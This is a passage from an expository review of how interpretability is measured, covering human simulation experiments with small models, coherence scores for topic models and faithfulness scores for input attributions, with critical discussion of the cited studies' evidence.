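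The team recruited 1,000 people and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had fully tried to answer correctly. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on synthetic data with two, three or five variables. Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for one input. For the regression and the network, a form with blanks led them through each multiplication and addition. They then gave the output for a slightly changed input, without a form but with their earlier calculations in view.

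| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Someone guessing independently each time would be right 50% of the time on each input and 25% of the time on both. People did clearly better with the decision tree than with the other models. They did better with logistic regression than with the neural network on the changed input, but the difference on the original input was not significant, perhaps because the forms for the two models were so alike. On the changed input, people did no better with the network than by guessing.

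The hospital model is a logistic regression, so the score for logistic regression is relevant to it. People with at least a high-school education, given a form to fill in and at most five variables, calculated the output correctly 64% of the time. A better display or training might have helped them, but calling a model "interpretable" did not guarantee that people could carry out the calculation.

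The evidence for the operation count is mixed. People took longer as the number of operations rose, partly because the forms made them carry out the operations one by one. Accuracy fell clearly with the count only for decision trees, where the count is three times the number of branch points plus two. The result therefore supports path length as a proxy in trees but provides little evidence about operations in general.

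For the other two kinds of model, the count is the same for every input, so each supplies at most four values, one per data set. The ranges for logistic regression and neural networks also do not overlap. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, but the cause could have been the number of operations or something else about networks. In the workshop version of the paper, Slack and colleagues write that the measure lets researchers analyse other kinds of model "without running a user study". Their data do not support that use, and in the longer version they ask for further work on whether the measure generalises.

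### Simulating a model, following it and correcting it

A bed manager who can reproduce a model's output has gained little unless this helps with a decision, such as when to trust the model and when to overrule it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured both how well people could simulate a model and how they used its output in decisions, including when they trusted or overruled it. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total (1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800) and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

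Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's weight for each variable, and the rest saw only a black box. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment and received the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

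In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict (*g*), saw its actual prediction (*m*) and then gave their own estimate of the price (*p*). The difference |*m* − *g*| measures how badly participants simulated the model, and |*m* − *p*| measures how far their own estimate was from the model's prediction.

People simulated the two-variable model with visible weights better than any other version. But they did not follow it more closely than the eight-variable black box, even though copying the model would have made their estimates more accurate. The first experiment was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller effect. The third experiment instead measured how far people moved from their initial estimate toward the model's prediction, as a share of the distance between the two, and also found no significant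 difference.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom. To test whether people could catch errors, the team invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the team found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model's price.

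Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes of the mistake. The display of weights may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People may also have stuck too closely to their own guess at the model's output. If so, success at forward simulation would have contributed to the mistake, because those who simulated the model well had just written down a price that was too high.

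The later experiments support the idea that visible weights distract people. When people priced every apartment before they saw the model, the harm from visible weights disappeared. The fourth experiment dropped the simulation question, so participants had no guess about the model's prediction to stick to, and the harm came back. It disappeared again when a message warned people about the unusual combination. Visible weights were therefore not harmful in every design, but they did not help people correct errors in any of the four experiments.

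The number of variables had little to do with this harm. The team saw no strong effect of it on error correction and used only two-variable models in the fourth experiment. It did affect simulation, in combination with visibility. In an analysis that the team had not preregistered, people predicted the output of the eight-variable model with visible weights less well than that of the other three versions, including the black boxes. The Medellín model has nine variables, so this result gives no reason to expect that visible weights make it easy to follow, although its users are hospital staff rather than laypeople estimating apartment prices.

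### Measuring people instead of choosing a count

If no single count is right, a team can put people into the search for a model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, did this by replacing the prior belief in small models with a measurement. A model's interpretability score is a fixed maximum time minus the average time that people need to predict its output, and a model that takes longer than the maximum scores zero. The search runs as follows:

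1. Train several hundred varied models and keep those that pass an accuracy threshold.
2. Give people one of these models and time them as they predict its output for several inputs.
3. Use the times so far to estimate the time for every untested model, on the assumption that models which rely on similar variables take similar times. Each estimate has an average μ and an uncertainty σ.
4. Test the model with the lowest μ − σ next, which may be one that looks fast or one about which little is known. Then return to step 3.

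This procedure needs far fewer human tests than timing people on every model. For neural networks, which people cannot simulate directly, the team fits a small decision tree to the network's behaviour around each input and tests people on the tree.

Before testing with people, the team compared four proxies: the number of nodes in the tree, the number of variables in the whole tree, the average path length and the average number of different variables on a path. They used four data sets, which covered synthetic data, edible and poisonous mushrooms, census income and types of forest cover. The best model by one proxy could rank far down the list by another. Computing the right proxy on a handful of inputs could identify a good model more reliably than computing the wrong one on a thousand.

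The team then ran the search with people on the mushroom and census data. Response times fell as the search went on. The search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and one with the fewest variables on the census data. The algorithm had no access to any of these counts. Lage, Ross and colleagues conclude that different notions of interpretability matter on different data sets.

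That conclusion is much less certain than the disagreement between the proxies, which can be calculated directly. The participants were nine people for the mushroom data and seven for the census data, all machine-learning graduate students or postdocs. Each search covered ten models, and the differences were not statistically significant. The final models also took people about as long as the best models by the ordinary proxies, so the search was not clearly better than a well-chosen count.

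A pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk shows why the team used so few people. On average, 33 participants needed 31.6 seconds per question for a tree with medium-length paths, and 24 others needed 30.9 seconds for a tree with long paths. Times varied so much between people that the pilot could not detect a difference between the two trees, and a full search with samples of that size would have cost about $1,000. The team instead had a small group answer questions about every model, which removed much of the variation between people.

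### When people do better with more

Some studies favour larger models. Lage, Ross and colleagues cite a case, reported by Lavrač in 1999, in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Lage, Chen and colleagues cite two other studies. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) found that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied how much of a recommender system an explanation covered and found that completeness was important for building an accurate picture of the system.

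Part of this conflict comes from treating different outcomes, such as preference and speed, as one. A doctor can prefer a long tree, perhaps because it includes the symptoms that any doctor would check, and still need more time to use it. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) studied explanations in clinical decision support and found that very detailed ones increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short or absent explanations prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust. Shorter explanations would therefore be better there for a hospital that worries more about over-reliance than about low trust.

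The finding on completeness is harder to dismiss because it concerns understanding rather than taste. In the alien experiments, the rule set on the screen was the whole model, so a short one left nothing out. But when an explanation summarises a larger system, a shorter version may leave out something the reader needs. Counts of lines or variables are therefore best supported as measures of quality when the explanation is the whole model.

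More recent work also gives reason to doubt that designers can improve understanding through compactness alone. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, Popowski and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict what various algorithms would do. People were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions in the title and 54% of the time for the others. For most algorithms that failed even one condition, people's accuracy was close to the baseline rate. The experiment did not repeat the earlier tests of rule length or number of variables.

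### Which claims about size have human support

Each count has support only for particular models and outcomes.

| Proxy | Where teams tested it | What a lower count improved | What it did not clearly improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| New concepts | Handwritten decision sets | Time to a correct answer, rated difficulty | Accuracy |
| Lines and output terms | Handwritten decision sets | Rated difficulty, and time in one of two domains | Accuracy |
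| Repeated terms | Handwritten decision sets | Nothing significant | Time, rated difficulty, accuracy |
| Path length, or operations | Decision trees on invented data | Time and accuracy of simulation | Comparisons between kinds of model |
| Number of variables | Linear models with two or eight | Simulation, when the weights were visible | Following good predictions, correcting bad ones |

The best-supported claim is that people work out the output of a small, fully visible model faster or more accurately than that of a larger one of the same kind. The evidence comes from experiments that deliberately varied model size, mostly with laypeople and invented or simplified tasks. Sierra-Botero and colleagues could cite this claim as a reason to expect hospital staff to simulate a nine-variable model better than a 52-variable one, although both sizes lie outside the range that Poursabzi-Sangdeh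 and colleagues tested. The claim gives no reason to expect that staff would notice more of the model's errors.

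## Coherence scores for topic models

A topic model is a statistical method that summarises a large collection of texts as a set of topics. Each topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, and each document is a mixture of topics. Readers normally see only a topic's five or ten most probable words. Software usually displays the same number of words for every topic, so counting them does not help to tell good topics from bad ones. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) shows two topics learned from news articles. Most people would say that "farmers, farm, food, rice, agriculture" is about agriculture, but it is hard to say what "stories, undated, receive, scheduled, clients" is about. Political scientists and literary scholars use topic models to explore collections too large to read, and a list they cannot make sense of does not help them.

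For years, developers compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the words of documents left out of its training data. This measures how well the model predicts text. Researchers assumed without testing that a model that predicted text well would also produce topics that meant something to people.

### The intruder test

Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, designed two tests of that assumption. In word intrusion, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder in random order, and picks the word that does not belong. The intruder has a low probability in this topic but a high probability in another, so it does not stand out just by being rare. Most people quickly find "apple" among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. If the topic's own words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and a guess is right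 one time in six. The topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. (Researchers have since adapted this test to the features of sparse autoencoders.)

Topic intrusion tests whether the model has matched topics to documents sensibly. A person reads a document's title and first few sentences and sees four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the document's most probable topics, and the fourth is chosen at random from its low-probability topics. The person picks the topic that does not fit.

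The team fitted three kinds of model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is the best known. The older probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) makes no assumptions about how documents mix topics. The correlated topic model (CTM) can learn that certain topics tend to appear together. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did each task.

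CTM predicted unseen documents best in most settings, but people did worst with its topics on both tests. Models with higher likelihood also tended to score lower on word intrusion, and Chang and colleagues suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become more numerous and fine-grained. On topic intrusion, LDA and pLSI scores stayed nearly constant as the number of topics changed, while CTM's scores fell as its likelihood rose.

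As Chang and colleagues note, part of CTM's poor result may come from the test. If two topics are closely related, an intruder from one can seem to fit the other, and people will miss it even when the topic makes sense. The study shows that a developer cannot assume that higher likelihood means clearer topics, but it compared only three kinds of model, so it does not establish that raising likelihood generally makes topics worse.

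### Building a score from word counts

Human tests are slow, so researchers looked for a score that would predict their results. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) asked nine people to rate 237 LDA topics from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful), and compared the ratings with many candidate scores based on a dictionary-like database, Google searches or Wikipedia. The most consistent score, also one of the simplest, measures how much more often two of the topic's words occur within ten words of each other on Wikipedia than they would by chance, and averages the result over all pairs of words. Its Spearman correlation with the human ratings was between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on the collection and the type of average.

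A coherence score only has to match the raters' combined ratings, which are less noisy than one person's, so it can agree with them more closely than a single rater does. Newman and colleagues nevertheless treat the agreement between one rater and the other eight, at best 0.79 for news and 0.82 for books, as the upper limit for any score. If the nine raters were equally reliable, an agreement of 0.79 would put the noise ceiling at roughly 0.97. The score was therefore about as good as one more rater, which is impressive for a method based on counting words, but well below the ceiling.

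In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011) proposed a related score that uses the model's training documents instead of an outside collection. It measures how probable one topic word is in a document that contains another. Lau and colleagues report that this score correlated well with ratings on the same three-point scale. Mimno and colleagues also changed LDA's training to favour words that occur together, and the resulting topics scored higher on their measure than those from ordinary LDA.

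The score that became standard is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words *a* and *b*, it is

NPMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))] / −log P(*a*, *b*)

Here P(*a*) is the share of text windows that contain *a*, and P(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both *a* and *b*. The value is 1 if the words only appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never appear together. A topic's score is the sum or average of the values for all its word pairs, so a topic with ten words has 45 pairs to score.

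Suppose a reference collection has 1,000,000 windows. "Farm" appears in 1,000 of them, "rice" appears in 1,000, and the two appear together in 100. If the words occurred independently, they would be expected to appear together in 0.001 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1 window, so they co-occur 100 times as often as expected. With logarithms to base 10, the numerator is log 100 = 2, the denominator is −log 0.0001 = 4, and NPMI is 2/4 = 0.5.

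The denominator reduces a bias towards rare words. Lau and colleagues found that people gave the top rating to both "album, band, music, release, song" and "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor". The unnormalised score was much lower for the music topic because its words are so common, while the two NPMI scores were close. But NPMI still favours rare words. If two words each appear in only 10 windows and share one, a tenth of the windows that contain one word also contain the other, as with "farm" and "rice". Yet the numerator doubles to 4, and NPMI rises from 0.5 to 0.67, even though the evidence is now a single shared window.

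### How well the scores matched people

To check NPMI, Lau and colleagues reused the topics from Chang and colleagues' study and collected about eight new ratings for each. When they averaged the scores for each model, NPMI correlated with the ratings at 0.84 to 0.98. These correlations are relevant to choosing between models, but each is based on only nine models per collection. For single topics, the correlation was 0.64 to 0.74.

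The two human criteria, intruder scores and ratings, also correlated more strongly across models (0.90 or more) than across topics (about 0.65). One reason is that people can mistake an odd word in a coherent topic for the intruder. People rated a list about companies as highly coherent, but many picked "loch" as the intruder, and only a quarter found the real one. Conversely, everyone found the intruder among "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", although people rated the topic as close to meaningless.

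Lau and colleagues also trained a program to perform the intruder test. Across individual topics, its results correlated with people's at 0.55 to 0.65, while two random halves of the human answers correlated at about 0.75. Anyone who wants to replace the human judges with a language model needs to make the same comparison across individual topics.

In *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures*, Röder, Both and Hinneburg (2015) broke existing scores into interchangeable parts, recombined them into 237,912 variants and compared each with human ratings from six data sets. The best variant, C_V, had an average correlation of 0.73, against 0.65 for NPMI and 0.36 for the score of Mimno and colleagues. C_V compares words by the other words that appear near them. Two rival car brands may rarely appear in the same passage, but both appear near "road" and "speed", so C_V can still treat them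 as related.

With so many candidates, the best result is probably partly due to luck. Röder and colleagues left out each data set in turn, and C_V or a close variant always had the highest average on the other five, so the choice did not depend on any one data set. But those averages come from the same data used to choose the measure, so they do not show how well it would do on new topics.

### The same scores on neural topic models

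Neural topic models use continuous representations of words and neural network training methods, and their developers reported higher coherence than LDA. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers that introduced such models. All claimed better topics, but none included human judgements of coherence. About three quarters did not explicitly name the collection used for the word counts. Several counted words as co-occurring if they appeared anywhere in the same document, a setting that nobody had checked against human judgements for NPMI.

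Hoyle and colleagues trained LDA and two neural models, Dirichlet-VAE (D-VAE) and the Embedded Topic Model (ETM), on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They tried 164 settings for each kind of model, discarded versions with very repetitive topics, and kept the version with the highest NPMI. This gave 50 topics for each model on each collection. At least 15 people judged each topic in each of two tasks, word intrusion and a three-point rating. They calculated that the eight annotators in the earlier studies were too few to detect differences between models reliably.

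D-VAE clearly had the highest NPMI score, and LDA was a clear second, but people's results varied little between models. They found 70% to 80% of the intruders and gave average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8. D-VAE did better than LDA in the intruder task, but LDA did better in the ratings.

The correlation across individual topics was also lower than in the earlier studies. The table gives the correlation with human ratings when the word counts come from Wikipedia.

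| Study | Models that produced the topics | Score | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues | LDA | Unnormalised | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Lau and colleagues | pLSI, LDA, CTM | NPMI | 0.64 and 0.72 |
| Hoyle and colleagues | LDA, D-VAE, ETM | NPMI | 0.41 and 0.48 |

Lau and colleagues used Pearson correlation, and the other two teams used Spearman. Lau and colleagues say Spearman gives higher values on this task, so the choice of coefficient does not explain the drop.

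A modest correlation with human scores could still be enough to choose between models, so Hoyle and colleagues estimated how often automatic scores would mislead a developer. They drew two random sets of 50 topics from the 150 for a collection, treated each set as one model's output, and tested whether the sets differed in automatic scores and in human scores. They repeated this 1,000 times. Depending on the collection and the task, between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI did not correspond to a meaningful difference in the human scores. For the best versions of C_V, the figure was about 20%.

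Errors were also common in the other direction. The human scores showed a significant difference in 47% to 78% of the cases where NPMI showed none. This is partly because each set had 50 automatic scores but at least 750 human ones, so the human comparison could detect smaller differences.

Obscure vocabulary explains some of the disagreement. People said they knew the words in more than 90% of cases for LDA and ETM, but in only 70% for D-VAE. One D-VAE topic began "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae". Topics with higher NPMI tended to have less familiar words, which is consistent with the rare pair in the worked example. The topic "medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients" had a low NPMI of 0.13, though 96% of people found its intruder. When the team removed answers from people who did not know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose considerably, but the automatic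 scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

Hoyle and colleagues had another reason to be suspicious before they began. Many neural topic models start from word representations that encode which words occur together, so these models could produce topics with a high NPMI without describing the collection well. Their results did not support this concern, because ETM uses such representations and ranked last by NPMI.

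### When a validation expires

The studies from 2010 to 2015 were sound evidence about the topics they sampled. Researchers kept relying on them after the models changed, much as doctors might keep using time to progression in bowel cancer after new drugs had weakened its link to survival. A validation can become outdated even if the score is still calculated the same way. One warning sign is a value outside the range in the original study. Hoyle and colleagues point to a neural model from 2020 with NPMI values far higher than those Lau and colleagues had compared with human ratings, so the claim that its topics were clearer was an extrapolation.

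The switch to neural models may not have caused the whole drop in correlation. Newman and colleagues chose their collections to produce topics of varied quality, whereas Hoyle and colleagues compared carefully tuned models whose topics were mostly good. That narrower range could have lowered the correlation by itself. The 2021 study also pooled topics from all three models when calculating its correlations. Separating the two explanations would require LDA topics and neural topics of similarly varied quality, with a correlation calculated for each group.

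If neural models are the reason NPMI stopped matching human judgments, developers might solve the problem with a new score validated on neural topics. If the range is the problem, NPMI may never have been precise enough to separate good models, and developers will have to ask people whenever the models they are comparing are close.

Researchers who validate coherence scores against people's judgements will also have to choose those people with care. One LDA topic from the *New York Times* began "bedroom, room, bath, taxes", and only 23% of crowdworkers identified the intruder word added to it. The topic's words come from the newspaper's property listings, so someone who knew the archive might have recognised it. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that evaluation should start from the needs of the people who use topic models.

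## Faithfulness scores for input attributions

An attribution gives each pixel, word or input variable a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. Like a topic's word list, it has to make sense to its readers, but it also has to describe the model accurately. SHAP, which the Medellín team applied to its hospital model, produces attributions. Software often displays them as a heat map, with the strongest colours on the most important words or pixels.

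Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, use the example of a film-review classifier that gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" only an 18% chance of being negative. A heat map might show "handsome" as the word that misled the classifier, but the plausibility of this explanation is no evidence that the classifier relied on that word. Researchers have therefore proposed many scores for faithfulness, most of which measure how the output changes when the input is changed.

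### Removing words and measuring the change

Suppose a classifier gives "a truly wonderful film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an attribution assigns 0.60 to "wonderful", 0.20 to "truly", 0.10 to "film" and 0.05 to "a". If "wonderful" matters most, removing it should lower the probability more than removing any other word. A deletion test removes the words in order of attribution and records the model's output after each step. The table also shows the reverse order.

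| Words removed | Highest attribution first | Lowest attribution first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.60 ("a truly film") | 0.94 ("truly wonderful film") |
| 2 | 0.55 ("a film") | 0.91 ("truly wonderful") |
| 3 | 0.50 ("a") | 0.90 ("wonderful") |
| 4 | 0.50 (blank) | 0.50 (blank) |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.84 |

If the graph has five bars of equal width and a total width of 1, the average equals the area under the curve. The deletion score is 0.62, and lower is better because it means the output fell early. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the words back, highest attribution first. It passes through the same inputs as the right-hand column, from bottom to top, so the insertion score is 0.84, and higher is better. Some researchers report the area between the two curves, 0.84 − 0.62 = 0.22.

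Two related scores use a single cutoff in the word ranking. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. With one top word, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score.

All these scores depend only on how the attributions rank the words, so multiplying every attribution by ten would leave them unchanged. Infidelity also depends on the sizes of the attributions, so a perfect ranking can still have high infidelity. It is the average, over random changes to the input, of the squared difference between the change in output predicted from the attributions and the actual change. Here, removing "wonderful" is predicted to lower the output by 0.60 but lowers it by only 0.35, so the squared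 difference is (0.60 − 0.35)² = 0.0625.

### Why a drop in output is hard to interpret

The classifier's training data probably contained nothing like "a truly film." Some of the drop from 0.95 to 0.60 may be due to the broken English rather than the loss of "wonderful." Images with blacked-out pixels raise the same problem.

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of faithfulness scores, shows how large this effect can be because it includes scores for random attributions. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, masking pixels in random order lowered the output by 0.599 on average. Masking them in the order given by Grad-CAM, a popular method that makes coarse heat maps from a late layer of the network, lowered it by 0.628. Nearly all of Grad-CAM's apparent success on this score could therefore come from damage that any masking would do. On the area between the curves, which largely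 cancels such damage, Grad-CAM scored 0.424 and the random order scored 0.008.

ROAR retrains the classifier after each round of removal so that it becomes familiar with images that have missing pixels. But the result then describes the retrained classifiers instead of the one whose prediction needed explaining. Researchers also have to choose what replaces the removed pixels, and attribution methods that use the same replacement internally have an advantage. Li and colleagues suspect that LIME scores well on text for a similar reason, because the way it computes attributions partly overlaps with the test.

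Removing one part at a time can also be misleading when parts can replace each other. In "a wonderful, superb film", either adjective may be enough for a positive prediction, so removing one changes little even if the classifier relies on both. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that such tests rely on the assumption that each part contributes independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse.

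### How far the scores disagree

Li and colleagues compared attribution methods for nine image classifiers and five language models. They measured the average drop, the area between the curves and infidelity, as well as how closely an attribution agrees with the average attribution for several other models and how well it finds a patch planted in the image. Their results for ResNet-50 include Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad, which averages that sensitivity over noisy copies of the image.

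| Attribution | Average drop | Area between curves | Agreement across models | Infidelity (lower is better) | Finding the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

Each of the three methods comes first on at least one score, so the developer of any of them could claim that theirs is best. Correlations between pairs of scores ranged from −0.17 to 0.59 across all the models and methods, with infidelity reversed so that higher always means better. The average drop and the area between the curves share half their calculation but correlated at only 0.29.

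Newer comparisons find different patterns of agreement. For models that read documents, *DocXEval* (2026) reports strong rank correlations among five scores, including sufficiency, the area between the curves and a version of the average drop. Infidelity correlated with none of the other scores in that study, but agreed moderately with two in the M4 benchmark. The ranking of methods can also change with the model and data set, as *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found with eight attribution methods, six kinds of image model and four data sets.

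A correlation between two scores across every combination of model and method mixes differences between models with differences between methods, but someone choosing a method has only one model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) therefore ranks four methods within each combination of data set, model and data split, and averages the results over 1,040 such combinations. Its score turns each explanation into a small predictor and tests how well that predictor reproduces the model's output on unseen data. This score had a rank correlation of 0.45 with faithfulness correlation, an older score that hides random groups of variables. The paper notes that the two scores might differ because they measure different things or because they test the explanation in different ways, and that its design cannot separate these causes.

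*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the disagreement as a matter of definition, since accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *DeepFaith* (2025), by contrast, argues that many widely used scores fit one theoretical framework and uses that framework to derive a single objective for training an explainer. A shared framework would make the scores easier to compare, but it would not show that an explainer trained on the objective explains the model correctly, and training on a score can exploit the score's errors.

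The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends, for now, using several different scores and reporting where they disagree. This is better than averaging them into one number, as Li and colleagues do for part of their analysis, because an equal-weight average treats every score as equally informative, which nobody has shown.

### Do more faithful attributions help people?

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether attributions with better deletion scores are more useful to people. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks, each with a different classifier. The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. The second classified leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

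Participants studied five images with the model's answers and heat maps from one attribution method. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without heat maps, and went through this cycle three times. A map shown during the test could reveal the model's answer without helping participants understand how the model works. One comparison group saw no heat maps, and another saw maps, unrelated to the model, that marked visually striking areas. After exclusions, each group had about 30 people per task.

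A method's utility is people's accuracy with its heat maps divided by people's accuracy without heat maps. On the husky task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps were right 82.5% of the time on average and people without maps 61.6%, so Grad-CAM's utility was 1.34. An asterisk in the table marks values significantly above 1.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
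| Occlusion (covers one region at a time) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency (plain sensitivity) | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Attributions with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful, and the least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks were among the best by deletion. Poor faithfulness did not explain the failure on the fox task either. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which parts of an image the model uses, but not which properties of those parts. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, for example, the reader has to guess which property of the ears matters. Consistent with this, methods were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in the two classes.

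The evidence against a link between deletion scores and usefulness is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Each task compared only six methods, and with six points a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The methods also barely differed in utility on the leaf task. These tests could have missed a moderate positive link, and the main comparison used only deletion, one of many faithfulness scores. Still, the results do not support the claim that a better deletion score makes an explanation more useful.

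The study also doesn't show that deletion fails to measure faithfulness, because a sound measure of faithfulness could easily correlate poorly with usefulness. A useful explanation must be clear as well as faithful. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful but of no use to a reader.

An earlier experiment seems to give a stronger result. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) used three attribution methods to choose which pixels of a face to show. A series of ten images revealed the face gradually, from the top-ranked 5% of pixels to the top 60%, and 62 people judged at each step whether it was angry or happy. Each person judged 300 images. Biessmann and Refiano also gave the masked images to the emotion classifier whose predictions the methods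 explained, which is a version of the insertion test.

The ranking by people's accuracy was clear, with guided backpropagation first, layer-wise relevance propagation second and the plain gradient last. The gaps were largest when about 15% of pixels were visible. The ranking by the classifier's accuracy was inconsistent, and the plain gradient did best at some mask sizes. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that scores computed without people do not represent what is useful to people.

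Two features of the experiment limit that conclusion. First, the classifier was right on only 59% of the test faces, while always answering "happy" would have been right on 61%. Such a weak model may be unable to rank any set of masks. Second, the people were recognising the emotion, not predicting the classifier's answer, so an attribution method that kept the outlines of eyes and mouths would have done well whatever the classifier relied on. The result therefore shows which masks leave a face recognisable. With guided backpropagation, people also tended to repeat the classifier's mistakes more often, which suggests why recognisability is not enough.

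### Comparing an explanation with one that people wrote

Another common approach is to ask people in advance which parts of the input justify the right answer, then score explanations by their overlap with those parts. For example, HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, requires a system to answer each question and select the sentences that support its answer.

One question is about the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. The reference has two sentences, one placing the town in the Kalahari and the other giving the desert's area. A system in the collection's published ranking answered correctly but selected the sentence about the Kalahari and an irrelevant one about the size of the town. Half of the sentences it selected were right (precision) and it found half of the reference (recall), so its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.5. The score would be the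 same if it had selected the sentence about the area instead of the one about the Kalahari, but that selection would be much more useful to a reader who wants to check the number.

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) tested whether such scores match people's experience. They took ten real systems from the HotpotQA ranking and built five artificial ones, such as one with correct answers and random supporting sentences. Seventy-five people, five per system, each judged 25 questions. Among other things, they rated how well the explanation helped them decide whether the answer was correct and understand how the system reached it.

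The team used Kendall's τ to compare the scores and human ratings. It is 1 if two measures put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. Most values were below 0.5, the value at which two measures order a quarter of the pairs differently. The official ranking uses a combined F1 for answers and supporting sentences, which correlated moderately with how well people said they understood the system's reasoning. But a factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together, did not group this F1 score with any human rating.

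With five raters per system, noise must have lowered these correlations, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the automatic scores for *answers* fell into the same group as people's ratings of whether the answers were correct. Other teams have also found weak correlations. Schuff and colleagues cite a comparison of ten text-overlap scores in which the best had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with ratings of written explanations. In another comparison, the best of 11 scores reached 0.39, while two human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82.

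The correlation between the official score and the ratings also fell over time as developers submitted new systems, for some ratings from moderately positive to slightly negative. Schuff and colleagues see this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people target it. That is plausible, but each 12-month window contains only some of the ten real systems. Later systems may also have been more alike in quality, which would lower the correlation even if nobody tuned a system to the score.

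A deeper problem with using overlap to measure faithfulness is that a reference records why a person thinks the answer is right, and the model may have reached it differently. Schuff and colleagues imagine replacing a system with one that makes its decisions differently but gives the same explanation. The explanation is just as plausible and overlaps just as much with the reference, but it is no longer faithful.

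### The case against human judges of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg extend this difficulty to all human judgement of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Everyone else can only assess whether it is convincing. They describe a judge who uses a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend and believes its explanation. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

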